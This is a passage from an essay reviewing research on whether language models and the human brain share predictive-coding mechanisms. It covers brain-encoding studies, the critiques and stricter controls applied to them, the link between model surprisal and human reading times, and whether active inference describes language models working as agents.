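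One of Schrimpf and colleagues' own findings complicates this conclusion. GPT-2 XL scored about 51% on average with random weights, before it had learned to predict anything. Random vectors of the same size that ignored context scored below 15%, so the architecture evidently contributes something, perhaps by mixing information from neighbouring words.

### Activity before the word arrives

If the brain predicts words, its activity should show signs of a word before the person hears it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for such signs using a total of 1,339 electrodes in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast.

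Fifty other people first guessed every word of the transcript from the words before it. On average, 28% of their guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The words that were easy for people to guess were mostly easy for GPT-2 to predict too (a correlation of 0.79).

A linear map from word vectors predicted some of the patients' brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before each word began. The result held after the researchers removed the information that each word vector shared with the previous one. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, activity before the word fitted the guessed word, and activity afterwards fitted the word the patients heard. This is good evidence that listeners anticipate words, and that the word they hear then overrides their guess.

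Goldstein and colleagues also describe both the brain and GPT-2 as comparing the prediction with the incoming word to calculate surprise. For GPT-2, the training program makes this comparison, as did the researchers when they looked up the probability that the model had given to each word. This doesn't show that the finished network makes the comparison itself. G. and Lindsey provide better evidence that a trained network does, because they changed the internal surprise signal in Llama 3.1 70B and observed the effect. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that the brain and the model process words by different internal mechanisms.

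Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, studied how far ahead the brain predicts. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories. They took each word's vector from GPT-2's eighth layer, added information about seven later words, and tested whether this improved the match with brain activity. The match improved most, by 23%, with the words two to eight places ahead, the last of them about three seconds later. The best match came from more distant words in frontal areas than in temporal areas, as one would expect if higher levels of the brain make longer-range predictions.

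When the researchers replaced the true future words with a continuation written by GPT-2, the gain was smaller but followed the same pattern. GPT-2 had only the words the listener had already heard, so its continuation added no information about the story beyond what the context implied. Some of the 23% could therefore come from the brain representing the topic and situation in detail, without forecasting particular words.

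### Prediction or useful features?

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) raised the main objection to this line of research. Predicting words well requires information about grammar, topic, word meaning and much else, and the brain needs the same information to understand language. A model could therefore match brain activity because its features are generally useful, even if the brain never predicted anything.

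To test this, they took 97 representations from various language systems and measured how well each matched fMRI recordings of five people listening to podcasts. They compared these scores with three other measures of the same representations.

| What the representation helps to predict | Correlation with brain match |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.847 |
| The other representations, on average | 0.864 |
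| Activity in an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

The correlation with next-word prediction is strong, but the correlation with general usefulness is equally strong. By the logic of the earlier studies, the last row would suggest that the brain understands English by translating it into German, although none of the listeners spoke German fluently. Antonello and Huth argue that correlations of this kind can't identify a cause, and they don't claim to have shown that general usefulness is the cause. Their argument also weakens Schrimpf and colleagues' case that prediction is special, because that case depended on which other tasks were tested.

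Antonello and Huth's other test compared layers within GPT-2. The last layers are best at predicting the next word, but the match with the brain peaked 60–80% of the way through the layers and then fell sharply. In the 12-layer version, adding the last layer to the ninth explained no more activity in any part of the brain. They argue that it should have done so in at least one part if the brain represented next-word predictions.

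I find this less convincing than the correlations. Lens readings from a different 12-layer model show that layers well below the top already contain much of the information behind the final prediction. The last layer may differ from the ninth mainly because it arranges that information for the output matrix, and we have no reason to expect the brain to do the same.

Antonello and Huth say that none of their results count against predictive coding as a theory of the brain. In their view, discovering a neural circuit that encodes prediction as a goal of language learning would support the theory.

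### Stricter controls

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) questioned whether the scores reflect language at all. Brain activity and model activity both change gradually over a story, so a linear map may find a relationship between them even when they are not aligned in time. Jia therefore compared each model's score with scores from deliberately unsuitable inputs, including random vectors, text with its words shuffled, and the model's activity shifted in time so it no longer lined up with the words.

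Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none also beat the best of these controls. Jia added three requirements. The model's pattern of matches across the brain had to resemble the pattern of matches between brains, removing a particular mechanism from the model had to reduce the match in the expected places, and the score had to approach the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 final assessments met all the requirements.

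Simulated data with a planted signal passed every test, so the negative result isn't due to tests that nothing could pass. Repeated brain recordings passed the pattern test in one dataset, though recordings from different people failed it in another. A bigger concern is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation to begin with. The models predicted nothing in most of this material, whereas the earlier studies found clear positive scores. Jia says the result isn't a general verdict on language models. The result is a good reason to use these controls, but it doesn't show that the founding results would fail them.

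### When models predict better than people

If brains and language models shared a method of prediction, better models should match human behaviour more closely. People read unexpected words more slowly, and until about 2022, models that predicted text more accurately also estimated reading times more accurately.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how this relationship then reversed. Beyond a certain accuracy, improving a model makes its surprise a worse guide to how long people spend on each word.

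They attribute this to memory. A child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion tokens, and models retain far more of the text they process. A model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't. Models can also look up any earlier word in a long text, whereas people forget names and phrases from a few pages back.

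In sentences such as "The old man the boat", readers first take "man" for a noun and then have to reconsider, which slows them down a lot. Language models predict only a mild slowdown. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model may have enough memory to track several possible sentence structures at once. If so, it has less need to correct a mistaken reading, because it was never relying on just one.

*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports, however, that larger models match brain recordings more closely. So a model can match the brain better while predicting words less like a person. This fits Antonello and Huth's explanation, because larger models have richer features and also predict words better than people do. Larger models also give the linear map more numbers to work with, which could account for part of the improvement.

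A match with reading times would be weak evidence anyway if researchers were free to choose any model that fits. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes this point mathematically. Let d(w) be the difficulty of each possible next word w, measured in any way at all. One can always define probabilities q that fit it:

q(w) = exp(−d(w)) / Z

−log q(w) = d(w) + log Z

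Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If three words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprise values are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, each 0.59 below the word's difficulty. Choosing the right probabilities can therefore make surprise explain any pattern of difficulty, so the theory is testable only if the probabilities come from a source other than the reading times. The same objection would apply to weakening a model's memory until it fits human readers, unless separate experiments on human memory determined how much to weaken it.

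### Prediction errors that researchers calculate

If the brain uses predictive coding, recordings should contain error signals as well as current estimates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for these error signals using language models. They split the activity of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into thousands of features and compared these with fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories.

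Features for meaning accounted for most of the match. At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, they reached a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for all features together. Features that tracked the uncertainty of the tuned lens's prediction reached only 0.087. There were fewer uncertainty features, which partly explains the gap, since even random features reached 0.198 when they were as numerous as the features for meaning.

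The researchers then defined a "semantic prediction error" for each meaning feature. They found the most similar feature four layers earlier, fitted a straight line from the earlier feature's activity to the later one's, and took whatever the line failed to predict:

error = later activity − (α × earlier activity + β)

If α is 1.5, β is 0 and the earlier activity is 2, the line predicts 3. If the later activity is 4, the error is 1. Adding these errors to the meaning features raised the correlation with the brain from 0.285 to 0.303.

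The researchers' software performs this calculation. The study gives no evidence that GPT-2 XL or Llama computes or uses the same quantity. A model would have difficulty computing it, because a layer can't subtract the value from four layers earlier unless an earlier layer has stored a separate copy.

The errors also differ from those of predictive coding, in which a higher level predicts the activity of a lower one. Here an earlier layer predicts a later one, so the error measures what the intervening layers changed, apart from simple rescaling. That change could be a correction, but it could equally be a fact that one of those layers retrieved. Guo and colleagues call their measure a simplified stand-in, describe the small gain as preliminary, and conclude that their results as a whole favour Antonello and Huth's account.

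### The same answer from different algorithms

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) use these levels to criticize the claim that prediction is central to language processing. They say in their subtitle that explaining human prediction takes more than "machine-estimated probabilities".

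In the number example, the problem is to find the s for which 2s equals 4. A predictive coding network starts from a guess and passes through 1.4, 1.64 and 1.784 on its way to 2. A calculator could divide 4 by 2 in one step. Given many such problems, the two would produce almost identical final values, and a linear map from one to the other would score close to 100% on new problems. A researcher would have to examine the intermediate values, or intervene on them, to see that one system corrects errors and the other doesn't.

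Encoding studies can show that a model and a brain represent similar information, which is part of the algorithmic level. They usually reveal little about the procedure that produced it, including whether that procedure uses an error signal and makes updates that depend on it. In a review in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a good match shows that models capture dimensions relevant to human language, but that claims about mechanism need further behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence.

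Some studies provide evidence about timing. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order in which brain responses to a word unfold. This is closer to a comparison of procedures, because it concerns a sequence of states. But any system that builds meaning in stages would produce an orderly sequence, even if it only passed information upward. In predictive coding, the lower levels should also change again after the higher levels respond, which an ordinary transformer's lower layers can't do for the same token.

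### Does the brain use predictive coding?

Arguing from the brain to the model also requires the theory to be right about the brain. Rao and colleagues see growing evidence that it is, citing neurons in the visual and auditory cortex that seem to encode predictions or prediction errors. They also cite a study of face-selective areas in which a large early response to an image in higher areas was followed by reduced activity in lower ones, as if a prediction from above had cancelled part of the signal.

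Reduced activity has other possible explanations, however. One, which researchers call sharpening, is that expecting an image quietens the neurons that don't represent it and leaves a weaker but clearer signal. Some researchers also question whether the theory can be tested at all. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026), which uses language models to rate the evidence for the theory's hypotheses, cites papers called *Is predictive coding falsifiable?* and *Testable or bust*.

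In language, much of the dispute concerns the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word doesn't fit. If someone says "I take my coffee with milk and socks", the large response to "socks" could be a prediction error. It could also reflect the work of fitting "socks" into the sentence after hearing it, which requires no prediction. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* accepts that prediction affects the N400 but endorses the view that comprehension probably combines anticipation with later integration. It describes predictive coding as a framework in which the two naturally interact.

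That flexibility is one of Antonello and Huth's concerns. Supporters of the theory can respond to their layer test by saying that the brain predicts concepts rather than words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but ask what observation would then count against the theory. The narrow algorithm from 1999 avoids this criticism because it specifies its units and updates. That specificity also makes it harder to confirm in people, because researchers can rarely record their individual neurons.

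### Language models as active inference agents

According to active inference, an organism can reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses by changing either its predictions or the world. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models fit this description better than their reputation as passive predictors suggests. The models' outputs affect the world when people follow their advice, run their code or publish their text, and some of that text ends up in the training data of later models.

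On this account, the models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving. An animal sees the result of a movement within a fraction of a second, whereas a language model's effect on the internet could feed back only when a successor was trained, which Kulveit and colleagues said happened about once a year. They expected developers to tighten the loop by training new models on old models' outputs, fine-tuning on conversations with users, or updating a model continuously as it runs.

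In this analogy, perception corresponds to training, in which the training program computes prediction errors and uses them to change the weights. Kulveit and colleagues therefore support the comparison between predictive processing and learning, but say little about whether a trained network corrects its predictions while it runs.

They also point out that a model's own output becomes part of its input, with nothing to separate it from the rest. They compare this to the delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people attribute their own actions to an outside force. Later evidence suggests that models can partly learn to separate them. In G. and Lindsey's experiments, Llama could often tell when someone else had written the start of its reply.

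Rao and colleagues, writing two years later, emphasized architecture more. In their theory, active predictive coding, each area of the cortex has one network that predicts the next state of the world and another that chooses actions. The second network sends a copy of each action to the first, which can then predict the result and compare it with sensory input. A language model uses a single network for both jobs, and its "actions" are tokens like any others. They argue that a model can write that an avocado is soft without having pressed one to find out.

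The other missing parts they name are a hierarchy that breaks tasks into reusable pieces and a memory for particular episodes. The brain can't keep a full record of everything it has sensed, so on their account it stores important events in the hippocampus and recalls them when needed. A transformer instead keeps all the text in its context window available and loses whatever falls outside it.

Rao and colleagues also cited test results as evidence, including poor scores on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles. Those results are out of date, because later models have scored much higher. The architectural differences remain, but low puzzle scores are no longer evidence that they limit performance.

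### How far tool use closes the loop

As of 2026, language models routinely work as agents that run code, search the web and operate other software. A coding agent might change a program, run its tests and read within seconds that two of them failed. The test result is an observation that the model didn't write, which plain text generation doesn't provide. If the agent expected the tests to pass, the result is evidence against its prediction.

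Kulveit and colleagues described web search and learning from the prompt as a minimal version of the closed loop. Agents go much further, since a long task can involve hundreds of actions, each chosen based on earlier results. The agent's command also stays in the text when the result arrives, so the model can compare the two at later positions. In that loose sense, the agent has a copy of its own action, as in Rao and colleagues' theory.

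In the stricter version of the loop, the consequences of a model's actions change the model itself. This mostly doesn't happen while an agent works, because its weights stay fixed, but developers can close the loop afterwards by training on records of what agents did. Saka's experiment, which took a gradient step after each block of a book, shows what continuous updating could look like, but the model only read the text and its predictions had no effect on it.

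None of this alters the forward pass. The program that runs the agent converts the test results into tokens, and the same layers process them like any other text, without feedback from higher layers to lower ones. Any correction happens in what the model computes and writes at later tokens.

Training on such tasks could still teach the layers to make better use of failed predictions. An agent that tries something else after an error message may be comparing the result with what it expected, or it may have learned that error messages call for another attempt. An experimenter could distinguish these by keeping the test results the same and changing only the expectation. This would involve replacing the keys and values stored before the tests with those from a run in which the agent expected the tests to fail. If the agent uses a prediction error, its next step should change.
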